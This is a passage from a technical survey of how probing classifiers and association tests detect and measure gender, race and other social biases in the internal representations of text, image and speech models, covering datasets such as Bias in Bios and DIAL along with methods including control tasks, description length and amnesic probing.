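# Finding and Reducing Sociocultural Bias in Learned Representations with Probes

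## What are probes, and what counts as bias in a representation?

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal vectors of a larger machine-learning model to test whether those vectors carry certain information. The information may be grammatical, such as the tense of a sentence, or social, such as the gender of a speaker or the culture a piece of music comes from. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the method to experiments from about 2015 that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. Researchers who study social bias took it up soon afterwards, and they use it to test whether a model's vectors carry a protected attribute, meaning a social characteristic such as gender or race on which decisions should not depend. Several methods for removing such information also start from a trained probe.

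Most of these models are self-supervised, meaning they learn by predicting parts of their own data, such as the next word of a text, without human labels. Training one is expensive, so companies and researchers usually take a finished model and build a small classifier on its vectors for their particular task. *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases* (Steed and Caliskan, 2020) gives the example of HireVue, which used models of this general kind to assess job candidates' video interviews. If the vectors carry a bias, any classifier built on them may inherit it.

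### From an input to a vector

A representation is the vector of numbers that a model computes for an input at a given layer (papers also write "embedding" or "activation"). The simplest kind is the word embedding, which gives every word one fixed vector. Princeton CITP's *Language necessarily contains human biases* describes a 300-dimensional space in which words with similar meanings lie close together.

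Newer models compute a vector for each word or pixel in its context, and revise it many times. iGPT, an image model from 2020 that Steed and Caliskan examined, shows the steps. It reads an image of 32 by 32 pixels as one long sequence and trains by guessing the next pixel. Each position in the sequence has a vector of 1,536 numbers, which passes through 48 blocks. Inside block $l$ the vector $h_l$ changes twice:

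$$a_l = h_l + \text{attention}(\text{norm}(h_l)), \qquad h_{l+1} = a_l + \text{mlp}(\text{norm}(a_l))$$

The attention step brings in information from other positions. The mlp, a small neural network, then transforms each position separately, and "norm" rescales the numbers to a standard range. GPT language models work the same way on words.

A researcher who wants one vector for a whole image or text has to choose how to get it. Steed and Caliskan averaged iGPT's 20th-layer vectors over all positions, because the last layer is used to predict pixels and the middle layers had proved better for recognising objects. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) used BERT, an older language model, and took the last-layer vector of a special marker that stands for the whole text.

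Such a model is not explicitly taught what gender is, but it can learn gender associations from images as it gets better at predicting pixels. For example, earlier studies of image collections, cited by Steed and Caliskan, found that men appeared more often with ties and suits and women more often with flowers.

### Training a probe

The usual form of the linear probe comes from Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. The model stays frozen: its weights do not change, and no training signal flows back from the probe. The researcher runs inputs with a known attribute through the model, records the vector at one layer for each, and stores it with its label. On most of these pairs the researcher fits a classifier. The rest, which the classifier has never seen, serve to measure how often it is right. For an attribute $Z$ and the vector $h_l$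 at layer $l$, the linear probe is

$$P(Z \mid h_l) = \text{softmax}(W h_l + b)$$

The matrix $W$ has one row of weights for each value of the attribute, and $b$ has one constant for each value. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to give the correct labels as much probability as possible. This is a convex problem, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local optimum.

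With two values, say "woman" and "man", the formula reduces to a single direction $w$ and a threshold. The probe computes the weighted sum $w \cdot h_l + b$ and guesses "woman" if the result is positive. Geometrically, a flat surface cuts the space in two, and the probe does well if most women fall on one side and most men on the other. (Concept erasure, the removal of an attribute from a representation, often works by deleting such directions.)

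How good a probe's accuracy is depends on the base rate. Always guessing "woman" is right 50% of the time if half of the examples are women, and 90% of the time if nine in ten are. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) say in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* that an attribute has "leaked" into a representation if a newly trained classifier can predict it better than chance.

Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers placed at many points in the model. They trained linear probes on ResNet-50, an image classifier, to identify the object in a picture, and the error fell from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% after the last block. A later layer cannot hold more information about the picture than an earlier one, so the drop shows that the information became easier for a linear classifier to use, which is what a linear probe measures. They also found that the random layers of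 an untrained network cut a probe's error on handwritten digits from 8% to 2%, so a good score does not prove that training put the information there. This is one reason researchers now add control tasks and other checks.

The procedure has carried over to large language models with little change. *LPASS* (2025) describes the typical arrangement, in which a linear probe after each layer takes the hidden states as input and predicts a simple property.

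### Encoded, associated, used

"This model has a gender bias" can mean at least three things. For a model that reads a nurse's biography, gender is *encoded* if a classifier can recover from the model's vector for the biography whether the nurse is a woman. Gender is *associated* with a stereotype if the vector for "nurse" is closer to "woman" than to "man", regardless of who the nurse is. Gender is *used* if changing the nurse's gender would change a system's decision about the nurse. A probe tests directly for encoding, but it does not test for association or use.

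Encoding a social attribute such as gender is not necessarily a fault. A translation system needs to represent whether a text is about a man or a woman to get the pronouns right, so a gender probe on its vectors should succeed.

Inferring that a model uses an attribute because its vectors encode it is the step most likely to go wrong. Belinkov points out that researchers train the probe after the model and separately from it, so the probe's accuracy shows a correlation between the vectors and the attribute, but not whether the model uses the attribute to make predictions. Experiments that alter the vectors have had mixed results. In one that Belinkov reviews, a team used a probe for singular and plural to adjust a language model's vectors, and the model got better at matching verbs to their subjects, so it evidently relied on that information. In another, researchers deleted what their probes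 had found about parts of speech and syntax, and found that high probe accuracy did not guarantee a large drop in the model's performance. A third group showed that a probe can recover a property even when that property was useless for the task the model was trained on.

### Measuring association without a classifier

Association tests compare distances between vectors and involve no training. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, introduced the best-known one, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT). They modelled it on the Implicit Association Test from psychology, which times how fast people pair words or pictures, and put closeness between vectors in place of reaction time. The test needs two sets of targets $X$ and $Y$, such as male and female names, and two sets of attributes $A$ and $B$, such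 as words for career and family. For a single vector $w$, the score

$$s(w,A,B) = \text{mean}_{a \in A}\cos(w,a) - \text{mean}_{b \in B}\cos(w,b)$$

is positive if $w$ lies closer to the career words. The effect size $d$ is the average score of $X$ minus the average score of $Y$, divided by the standard deviation of the scores over both sets. To get a p-value, the researcher pools $X$ and $Y$, splits the pool into equal halves in every possible way, and counts how often a split gives a larger difference than the real one.

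Steed and Caliskan replaced the words with photographs and called the result the Image Embedding Association Test (iEAT). They found that two self-supervised image models associated men with career and women with family, with effect sizes of $d = 0.62$ in iGPT and $0.74$ in SimCLRv2. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 is a large one. They found no significant effect in their test of attitudes to Black and white faces, but that test used only six pictures per group, and they warn that a null result does not show that a model is free of bias.

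A positive result can also mislead. *A Multidimensional Analysis of Social Biases in Vision Transformers* (2023) reports associations with skin tone and weight in the early layers of image models, before any concept of a person has formed, and connects many of them to pixel brightness. Other associations are accurate. Caliskan and colleagues note that word vectors partly reflect the actual distribution of men and women across careers. Whether that counts as bias depends on how the vectors are used, since an economist may want them to reflect the labour market but an employer sorting applications should not.

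"Bias probing" can also mean testing a language model with written sentences, without training a classifier or examining internal vectors. In *Social Bias Probing* (2023), Marchiori Manerba, Stańczak and colleagues combine 408 terms for religions, nationalities, genders and disabilities with stereotyped statements to make about 1.49 million test sentences, which they call probes. They record each sentence's perplexity, a measure of how improbable the model rates it, and count it as bias if the same statement becomes much more or less probable when the group changes. *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs* (2024) uses "probe" in the same sense. Such tests can reveal stereotypes in the text a model treats as likely, but they cannot show which layer encodes them.

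### Bias in Bios and the TPR gap

Much of the evidence on whether encoded gender affects decisions comes from one dataset, *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019). It contains 397,340 English biographies from sixteen crawls of the web from 2014 to 2018, each opening with a name, "is a" and a job title. They cover 28 professions, from 118,400 professors down to 1,406 rappers. The main task $Y$ is to predict the profession from the biography without its first sentence. The protected attribute $Z$ is gender, which the researchers inferred from the pronouns. The pronouns probably match how the subjects describe themselves, but this method allows for only two genders, and other people may have written some of the biographies. A "scrubbed" version of the dataset omits first names, pronouns and titles such as "Ms".

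This material let them study encoding and use separately. To study encoding, they trained classifiers to predict gender from scrubbed biographies, with equal numbers of men and women in each of 21 professions. A classifier given only which words occur was right 65.5% of the time, and a recurrent neural network 68.2%, against 50% for chance. Both were trained on the texts rather than on a frozen model's vectors, so the results show what any model could pick up from such material.

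To test whether classifiers use gender, the team trained them to predict professions from the full texts, then removed first names and swapped gender words such as "she" and "he". Between 4.6% and 12.2% of the predictions changed, depending on the classifier. The word-list classifier recognised some female rappers only after the swap, and it had originally classified 14.7% of them as models. The swap measures only the effect of explicit gender words, so it misses other cues such as "husband" or "women".

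To see whether one group fares worse, De-Arteaga and colleagues compare true positive rates. The true positive rate (TPR) for female surgeons is the share of women who really are surgeons whom the classifier labels as surgeons. The TPR gap for profession $y$ is the difference between the genders:

$$\text{Gap}_y = P(\hat{Y}=y \mid Z=\text{woman}, Y=y) - P(\hat{Y}=y \mid Z=\text{man}, Y=y)$$

Here $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted profession. The word-list classifier correctly identified 71% of male surgeons and 54.5% of female surgeons, a gap of −0.165. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those the classifier correctly identified. A recruiter who relied on it would start from a pool with a smaller share of women than the profession has.

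There are 28 such gaps, and Romanov, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, combined them into one number, the root mean square over the set $C$ of professions:

$$\text{Gap}^{\text{RMS}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{y \in C}\text{Gap}_y^2}$$

An example with three professions and invented rates:

| Profession | Women recognised | Men recognised | Gap | Gap squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
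| Surgeon | 0.55 | 0.71 | −0.16 | 0.0256 |
| Nurse | 0.80 | 0.70 | +0.10 | 0.0100 |
| Teacher | 0.75 | 0.73 | +0.02 | 0.0004 |

The squared gaps average 0.012, and the square root of that is about 0.11. A plain average of the gaps would be −0.013, because the gaps for surgeons and nurses nearly cancel out. Squaring also gives large gaps more weight, which is why Romanov and colleagues chose it. However, the result no longer shows which gender is worse off in which profession, and it weights all professions equally, so rappers count as much as professors. For comparison, Ravfogel and colleagues measured 0.203 with word lists and 0.184 with BERT before they tried to remove anything. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) also uses the sum of the gaps and the correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women.

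The TPR gap describes a classifier's decisions, but it can also be evidence of what the vectors encode. If the vectors for surgeons encoded nothing about gender, no classifier could tell male and female surgeons apart, and the gap would be zero apart from chance. A gap larger than chance therefore implies that gender, or something correlated with it, is encoded within the profession. But gender can be encoded without producing a gap. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that their neural network gave weight to the word "women" even in professions with little or no gap. Scrubbing shrank the gaps, but their correlation with the share of women in a profession only fell from 0.82–0.86 to 0.71–0.74.

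### The DIAL tweets

The standard dataset for race is a collection of tweets known as DIAL, for "dialectal". In *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) gathered 59.2 million geotagged tweets sent by 2.8 million users in the United States in 2013. They matched each location to a census area, typically of 600 to 3,000 people, and gave each user a profile by averaging the shares of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian residents in the places the user tweeted from. A statistical model then learned a vocabulary for each of the four groups. The model assumed that users' language roughly follows their profile, but allowed individual tweets to deviate. A tweet from a mostly Black neighbourhood could therefore be classified as something other than African-American English if its words better matched another group's vocabulary.

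Elazar and Goldberg turned the collection into a test for leakage. They kept tweets that the model had assigned to African-American or Standard American English with more than 80% confidence, and used the two dialects as proxies for Black and white authors. The main tasks include predicting whether a tweet's deleted emojis were positive or negative, and whether the tweet mentioned another user. They used 166,000 tweets for training and 10,000 for development, with both the task labels and the race labels split evenly.

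In the balanced set, knowing the race label alone does not help predict sentiment. Elazar and Goldberg trained a network on sentiment only, then trained a new classifier to predict the race label from the network's vectors. The classifier was correct 64.5% of the time.

Researchers can also skew the dataset on purpose. Ravfogel and colleagues raised the share of African-American English among the happy tweets from 50% to 80% and lowered it among the sad ones by the same amount. The TPR gap of their sentiment classifier grew from 0.19 to 0.45. Its accuracy also rose, from 76% to 84%, so anyone who measured only accuracy would have preferred the classifier trained on skewed data.

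The race labels rely partly on census profiles, which Blodgett and colleagues call a rough proxy. They stress that not all African-Americans speak African-American English and not all of its speakers are African-American. The labels also rely partly on the words of the tweets, and the 80% threshold removed the ambiguous cases, so text predicts the label unusually well. Elazar and Goldberg describe the data as an extreme case. A probe that succeeds on these tweets has detected a way of writing. How much that reveals about the author's race depends on how well neighbourhood and vocabulary indicate race.

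## When can a probe's result be trusted?

A probe's accuracy depends on the probe, the data and the labels as well as on the representation. A probe may score high because it learned the task itself or because it detected a feature that correlates with the attribute, and it may score low only because the test was too weak.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019) observe in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a powerful enough probe, given enough examples, can learn any task from vectors that preserve the whole input. Its accuracy is then weak evidence of how the model has organised the information. To measure this effect, they invented the control task, a version of the probing task with no real property for the probe to find.

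Their main example is grammatical. The probe receives the vector for a word in a sentence and has to choose among 45 parts of speech. For the control task, the researcher draws a random tag for each word in the vocabulary and keeps it wherever the word occurs, so that "dog" might always count as an adverb. The probe can only succeed by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang measured it on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

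| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally accurate on the real tags, but the large network could have got most of its score by memorising words. The choice of measure can also change which layer looks better. With a linear probe, ELMo's second layer was 0.6 points less accurate than the first but 5.4 points more selective.

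The 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* still presents selectivity as the baseline check for probes, and warns that when selectivity is low, researchers cannot tell whether a probe has exploited spurious features. The check needs some adapting for social attributes, because an attribute like the gender of a biography's subject is a property of the whole text. Belinkov points out that control tasks suit properties of single words, and that it is less clear how to build one for whole sentences.

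*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) suggests one way to check whether a probe relies on a confound. The researchers trained probes to predict which vectors from a language model's chain of reasoning would succeed when transplanted. Vectors from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. To rule this out, the researchers trained control probes on the same labels, shuffled among vectors from the same position. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 cases.

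The same method would work on *Bias in Bios*, a collection of biographies labelled by profession and gender. A researcher could shuffle the gender labels within each profession and train a control probe on them. The control probe could still learn that most nurses are women, but not how to tell a male nurse from a female one. The difference between the real probe's performance and the control probe's would measure how much the vectors encode about gender beyond the profession.

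### Models with random weights

Another check is to run the same probe on a copy of the model with random weights. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) did this with GPT-2. A linear probe identified parts of speech with 89.6% accuracy on the trained model and 38.8% on the random one. The random model still beat the 12.6% accuracy of always guessing the most common tag, because even random layers pass on information about the input word.

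Li and colleagues also used random weights to test the assumption that only the probe can learn a control task. If that were true, the representation would not affect the score. But the linear probe's accuracy on random tags fell from 48.8% on the trained GPT-2 to 35.8% on the random copy, and a small network's fell from 69.6% to 45.7%. Trained vectors evidently make words easier to recognise, which helps the probe memorise. A representation can therefore lose selectivity without any fault in the probe, so it seems safer to report both the control-task and random-weight results.

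### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$, but only Alice has the labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. With $K$ possible labels, she needs $n \log_2 K$ bits without using the vectors. If the vectors predict the labels, a probe can shorten the message.

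In the simpler of their two methods, the online code, Alice sends the labels in blocks $B_1, \dots, B_S$. She sends the first block without a probe. Both then train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to encode the next one, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue. The total length is

$$L_{\text{online}} = |B_1| \log_2 K + \sum_{j=2}^{S} \sum_{i \in B_j} \log_2 \frac{1}{p_{j-1}(y_i \mid x_i)}$$

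where $|B_1|$ is the number of labels in the first block, and $p_{j-1}(y_i \mid x_i)$ is the probability that the probe trained on the first $j-1$ blocks gives to the correct label of example $i$. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing and a confident mistake costs a lot. Compression is $n \log_2 K$ divided by this length.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that we encode the gender labels of 1,000 biographies, where each label is one of two genders. Without a probe, each label takes 1 bit, for a total of 1,000 bits. With probes, the first 100 labels still take 1 bit each, but the next 300 take 0.5 bits each with the first probe, and the last 600 take 0.2 bits each with the second. The total is 100 + 150 + 120 = 370 bits, a compression of 1,000 / 370 ≈ 2.7. If another model's vectors gave the same final probe but a weaker first one, so that the middle 300 labels took 0.9 bits each,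 the total would be 490 bits and the compression 2.0, even though the final accuracy could be identical.

The other method, the variational code, charges for the probe itself. The probe's weights become random variables with a learned distribution $q$, and the length is

$$L_{\text{var}} = \text{KL}(q \,\|\, p_0) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim q} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

The first term is the distance of $q$ from a distribution $p_0$ fixed in advance, and it grows as the probe's weights must be set more precisely. The second is the code length of the labels.

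Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment. On ELMo's word-embedding layer, a large probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), so selectivity was negative. But the online code was much longer for the random tags (302,000 bits) than for the real ones (173,000 bits). Of the ten probe designs they tried on this layer, eight were less accurate on the real tags than on the random ones, but description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

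Researchers have adopted the method for social attributes. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022) uses compression as its main measure of how easily a probe can extract gender, and *SocioProbe* (2022) reports description length alongside ordinary probe scores for sociodemographic attributes. In *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) measured how far each layer of several text models, including BERT and RoBERTa, compressed the gender labels of *Bias in Bios*, and compared each model with a copy that had random weights. In every model, compression fell to a low point near the final layers, where the random copy did noticeably better than the trained model, and then rose to its maximum in the last layer. A probe that beat chance at the low point would therefore be no evidence that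 training had put gender there. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar call a layer biased if it compresses gender clearly better than its random copy, although this is evidence only that the layer encodes gender.

Even with description length available, how strong a probe should be depends on the question. Pimentel and colleagues argue, as Belinkov reports, that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information a representation holds. A complex probe is therefore the right choice if the worry is that a determined user could recover a job applicant's gender. If the question is what a simple classifier built on the vectors is likely to pick up, ease of extraction matters more, and a linear probe or description length is the better choice.

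### Testing for use by deleting the information

All these checks test whether a vector encodes information, but the model's later steps may not use everything a probe can read. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tests whether the model uses the information by deleting it and observing how the model's behavior changes.

They studied grammatical properties in BERT, which predicts words from their context. They trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the directions it used, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they passed the altered vectors to BERT's word-prediction layer. If BERT relied on the property in those vectors, its predictions should get worse.

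The researchers added two controls. Deleting any directions damages a vector, so they also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. The deletion may also remove other information that correlates with the property, so they gave the model back the property's correct value and retrained its output step. If performance recovers, the loss of the property is enough to explain the damage.

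Before any deletion BERT predicted about 94% of the words correctly, in a setting where it could see the word itself. These are three of the six properties:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Words correct after deletion | After random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Part of speech (12 kinds) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

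A probe could easily detect where phrases start (always guessing the more common answer would be right 59% of the time), but BERT performed just as well after this information was deleted. Deleting part-of-speech information hurt its performance a great deal. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from deletion, though six is a small sample.

The result for grammatical relations is weaker than it looks. The procedure deleted 738 of the 768 directions in BERT's vectors, and deleting 738 random directions did nearly as much harm. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, both deletions left accuracy at 4.7%. By their own rule, this is no evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations to predict the word. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeated such tests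 with more precise deletion methods, which passed the random-direction control that the original method often failed.

A null result from amnesic probing also calls for caution, because the procedure removes only information that a linear classifier can read. After part-of-speech information was deleted from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers recovered most of it, losing only 6 to 13 points. Elazar and colleagues also warn that the probes may rely on features that merely correlate with the labels, in which case the deletion removes the wrong information.

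Goldfarb-Tarrant, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to gender in *MultiContrievers*. They trained 25 retrievers, models that turn questions and documents into vectors so that a search system can match them. Gender was easier to extract from these vectors than from those of the language models the retrievers started from, with compression 9% to 47% higher. Retrievers with more extractable gender also performed better on questions that require knowing someone's gender. The systems performed differently on questions about women and about men, and the difference persisted when the team removed gender from the vectors. They concluded that it came from the questions or the documents rather than from the encoded gender.

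That is one kind of system, but other evidence points the other way. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, which Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues cite, found that extractable gender does predict bias when a model classifies biographies. So encoded gender is a reason to run a deletion test on the system in question, but it can't replace the test.

### Why a probe can miss what is there

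If a probe for gender scores barely above chance, either the model encodes little about gender or the probe could not detect what the model encodes. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, give a mathematical account of the second possibility.

They start from a mismatch between tests and real text. Most bias probes use pairs of sentences such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", in which every sentence carries a demographic marker. In ordinary text many sentences carry none. Hai and Li call the share of marked texts $\alpha$ and assume that

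- the vectors of marked texts form two bell-shaped clouds, one per group, with the same spread and with centres a distance $s$ apart, measured in units of that spread;
- the vectors of neutral texts form a third cloud of the same shape, halfway between the two;
- a neutral text's vector says nothing about its label.

The probes are evaluated by AUC, the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a random member of one group than to a random member of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

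The best possible AUC follows from drawing one text from each group. Both are marked with probability $\alpha^2$. Their scores then differ by $s$ on average, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$ because each score varies independently by 1, so the probe orders them correctly with probability $\Phi(s/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function. With probability $2\alpha(1-\alpha)$ only one is marked, and the average difference is halved. With probability $(1-\alpha)^2$ neither is, and the probe can only guess. Together:

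$$\text{AUC} = \alpha^2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt{2}}\right) + 2\alpha(1-\alpha)\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{2\sqrt{2}}\right) + \frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{2}$$

At a very large separation, $s = 8$, the AUC is $\Phi(5.66)$, or effectively 1.0, if every text is marked. If only 30% are marked, the three terms are about 0.090, 0.419 and 0.245, and the AUC is 0.754, even though the model and its encoding of gender are the same. An infinite separation would raise the AUC in the 30% case only to 0.755, because the probe can do no better than chance on the 49% of pairs that contain no marker. Hai and Li prove that, under their assumptions, no nonlinear classifier can do better.

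The law also implies that any separation above about 4 gives an AUC of nearly 1, so a perfect score on marked pairs cannot be used to rank models.

### How many texts an audit needs

With $n$ held-out texts, half from each group, a probe that knows nothing still gets an AUC that varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{3n}$. An audit can only detect a signal that stands out from this noise. Hai and Li define the threshold $\alpha^*$ as the smallest share of marked texts at which a test with a chosen false-alarm rate finds the signal with a chosen probability. For weakly separated groups it is

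$$\alpha^* \approx \frac{2.05\,(z_1 + z_2)}{s\sqrt{n}}$$

where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the normal quantiles for the two chosen rates. They add up to about 2.49 for a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection. Above $s \approx 6$, greater separation no longer helps, and the threshold becomes

$$\alpha^* \approx \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{3n}}$$

The abstract gives only the first formula, but the second applies to every separation that Hai and Li measured with their standard test sentences. For $s = 20$ and $n = 300$, the first formula gives a threshold of 1.5% and the second gives 8.3%, so an auditor who used the first where the second applies would place far too much confidence in a null result.

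For strongly separated groups and the same error rates, their theory implies these sample sizes:

| Share of texts with a marker | Best possible AUC | Held-out texts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.755 | about 30 |
| 10% | 0.595 | about 230 |
| 5% | 0.549 | about 870 |
| 1% | 0.510 | about 21,000 |

Halving the share of marked texts roughly quadruples the number of texts needed. With a weak separation of $s = 1$, even a 5% share requires more than 10,000 texts. These minimums assume that the probe already has the best direction. In simulations, trained probes needed a share of marked texts 2 to 2.5 times the threshold. Cross-validation, which trains and tests on rotating parts of the same data, again roughly doubles the number of texts needed, because it makes the AUC of an uninformative probe vary more.

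Hai and Li conclude that an audit below the threshold should report "underpowered" and not "unbiased". That seems right, but their theorem covers only tests based on the AUC, so it does not support their claim that no audit could do better. If a few texts are very strongly marked, a test based only on the most extreme scores may detect them when the AUC does not. An auditor who can identify the marked texts in advance can also test those separately, which brings $\alpha$ back to 1. That test measures only what the model encodes when a text mentions the attribute.

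### The tests on six models

Hai and Li tested the law for gender, race, religion and age on BERT, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and four sizes of GPT-2. These models are small by current standards, and five of the six date from 2018 or 2019. For each attribute, they used templates to write 680 marked sentences, such as "The man works as a ..." and the same sentence with "woman". Another 680 neutral sentences used "person" or "individual" in the same contexts, with labels assigned at random. They trained linear probes on a middle layer, and no context appeared in both the training and the test data.

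With only marked sentences, all 24 combinations of model and attribute gave an AUC of 1.000, although the measured separations ranged from 8 to 40. With 300 sentences, 30% of them marked, the AUC fell to between 0.67 and 0.73, a little below the predicted maximum of 0.755. The researchers then varied $\alpha$ over nine values and predicted each curve from the separation measured at $\alpha = 1$. The typical error was 0.015 and the largest was 0.048, for gender in BERT. Among more flexible probes, a small neural network did slightly worse than the linear probe in the typical case, and a kernel classifier did clearly worse.

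The agreement is good, but the 24 successful predictions are a weaker test than they might seem. At separations of 8 or more, the law hardly depends on $s$ and reduces to $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\alpha(2-\alpha)}{2}$, so any model that clearly distinguishes "man" from "woman" would produce nearly the same curve. The experiments mainly confirm the arithmetic of dilution, in data built to satisfy its main assumption. The separations also shrank by about half or more when another language model paraphrased the template sentences, falling from 8.3 to 2.8 for gender in Qwen.

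The assumption that neutral texts carry no information about the label is the one most likely to fail outside controlled experiments. Hai and Li tested it by applying gender probes trained on marked sentences to neutral sentences about occupations. The probes separated male-dominated from female-dominated occupations with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.87, although no sentence mentioned a gender. This association did not affect the main experiment because the neutral sentences there had random labels. When Hai and Li instead made 75% of the neutral labels follow the stereotype, the AUC at small $\alpha$ stayed between 0.64 and 0.69, whereas the law predicts a fall towards 0.5.

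Real biographies resemble this second case, since most nurses are women. A probe may score above chance on texts with no explicit marker by detecting the occupation. The law does not apply to such a corpus unless the auditor also measures this leakage.

### Indicator tasks

Even without dilution, a linear probe can miss information in a form that no flat surface can separate. Levy, Goldman and Tsarfaty (2023), in *Is Probing All You Need?*, recommend adding what they call indicator tasks, which query the vectors without training a classifier. One example is WEAT, an association test that compares distances between groups of words.

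Their main experiment used BERT's vectors for words that are not explicitly gendered. They computed a gender direction from pairs such as "she" and "he", and labelled the 10,000 vectors furthest along it as feminine and the 10,000 at the other end as masculine. Then they applied RLACE, a method that removes the information a linear classifier needs to predict an attribute. A linear probe's accuracy fell from 99.95% to 48.7%, slightly worse than guessing. WEAT's effect size for career and family words fell only from 1.17 to 1.13. A second indicator, the correlation between a word's own bias and the share of biased words among its 100 nearest neighbours, fell only from 0.638 to 0.601.

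Levy and colleagues conclude that the probe missed bias that was still there, and that indicators are generally superior. The first conclusion is plausible, but the neighbour measure does not establish it. Their list of feminine words includes "lipstick", "pink" and "skirts", which would probably remain neighbours in any useful representation because their meanings are related. Indicators can also miss bias. When the researchers ran WEAT with words for art and science in place of career and family, they found no bias even before the deletion. Probes measure encoding and indicators measure association, so their results can differ without either being wrong.

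### What the labels measure

A probe learns to predict its labels, which in bias research are often stand-ins for the attribute of interest. Hai and Li's experiments represent race by sentences containing the word "White" or "Black", and age by sentences containing "young" or "elderly". A perfect score shows that the vectors distinguish those words. Hai and Li acknowledge that they did not test more than two groups per attribute, combinations of attributes, less explicit cues or languages other than English.

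Gender labels usually allow two values. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues checked 20 random examples from each of their two datasets by hand and agreed with all the labels from *Bias in Bios* and 88% of those from Wikipedia. Twenty examples cannot rule out an error rate of 10%, and agreement with the text does not show how the person described identifies. The Wikipedia data included about 180 non-binary labels in 6 million, but the team probed for only two genders, partly because of how compression is calculated. Adding a third class, however rare, increases the number of bits needed to send a label without a probe from 1 to 1.58, so compression could rise by more than half with no change in the representation. This gives researchers a reason to leave small groups out, but a probe trained without them gives no information about how the model represents them.

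A probe's result is also harder to trust when its race labels are inferred from dialect or location. The DIAL labels depend on a tweet's words and its author's neighbourhood, so a probe could match them perfectly and still be wrong about the race of many authors.

When labels are sometimes wrong about race, a probe's accuracy on them can overstate its accuracy on race. Elazar and Goldberg's classifier recovered the DIAL label from a sentiment model's vectors 64.5% of the time. If the label matched the author's race in 80% of cases (an invented figure), and the classifier agreed with right and wrong labels equally often, it would be right about race 58.7% of the time (0.645 × 0.8 + 0.355 × 0.2). Its lead over guessing would shrink from 14.5 points to 8.7. The assumption of equal agreement is also doubtful, because the classifier and the labels depend on the same words and may well be wrong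 in the same cases.

Whether a proxy is good enough depends on the harm in question. Dialect is the right thing to probe for if the concern is that a system treats African-American English worse than other English, whoever wrote the text. But if the concern is race, a dialect probe that performs at chance is weak reassurance, because names, places and topics may still reveal race.

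## What biases have been found in models of text, images, speech and music?

Researchers have mostly studied text, speech and music models with trained probes, and image models with association tests. The two methods measure different things, so "gender bias" may not mean the same thing for a language model as for an image model.

### How a language model acquires a gender bias

Most studies examine a finished model, but van der Wal, Jumelet and colleagues (2022), in *The Birth of Bias*, followed one through its training. They trained an LSTM, an older type of language model that reads text word by word, on about 90 million words of English Wikipedia. The model went through the text 40 times, and they saved copies along the way, most often during the first pass. They repeated the procedure from three random starting points.

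They trained a linear probe on each saved copy to tell female from male words, using the model's input vectors for 82 pairs such as "he" and "she". The probe was right about 85% of the time after one pass and 93% after three. A second probe received only the number in each vector that carried most of the gender signal. It started at chance and reached about 90% after four passes. The test set had about 33 words, so the gap between 90% and 93% is a single word. A third probe, which received everything except that number, matched the full probe at first and then got worse. Gender information was thus spread over the whole vector early on and later became concentrated in that one number.

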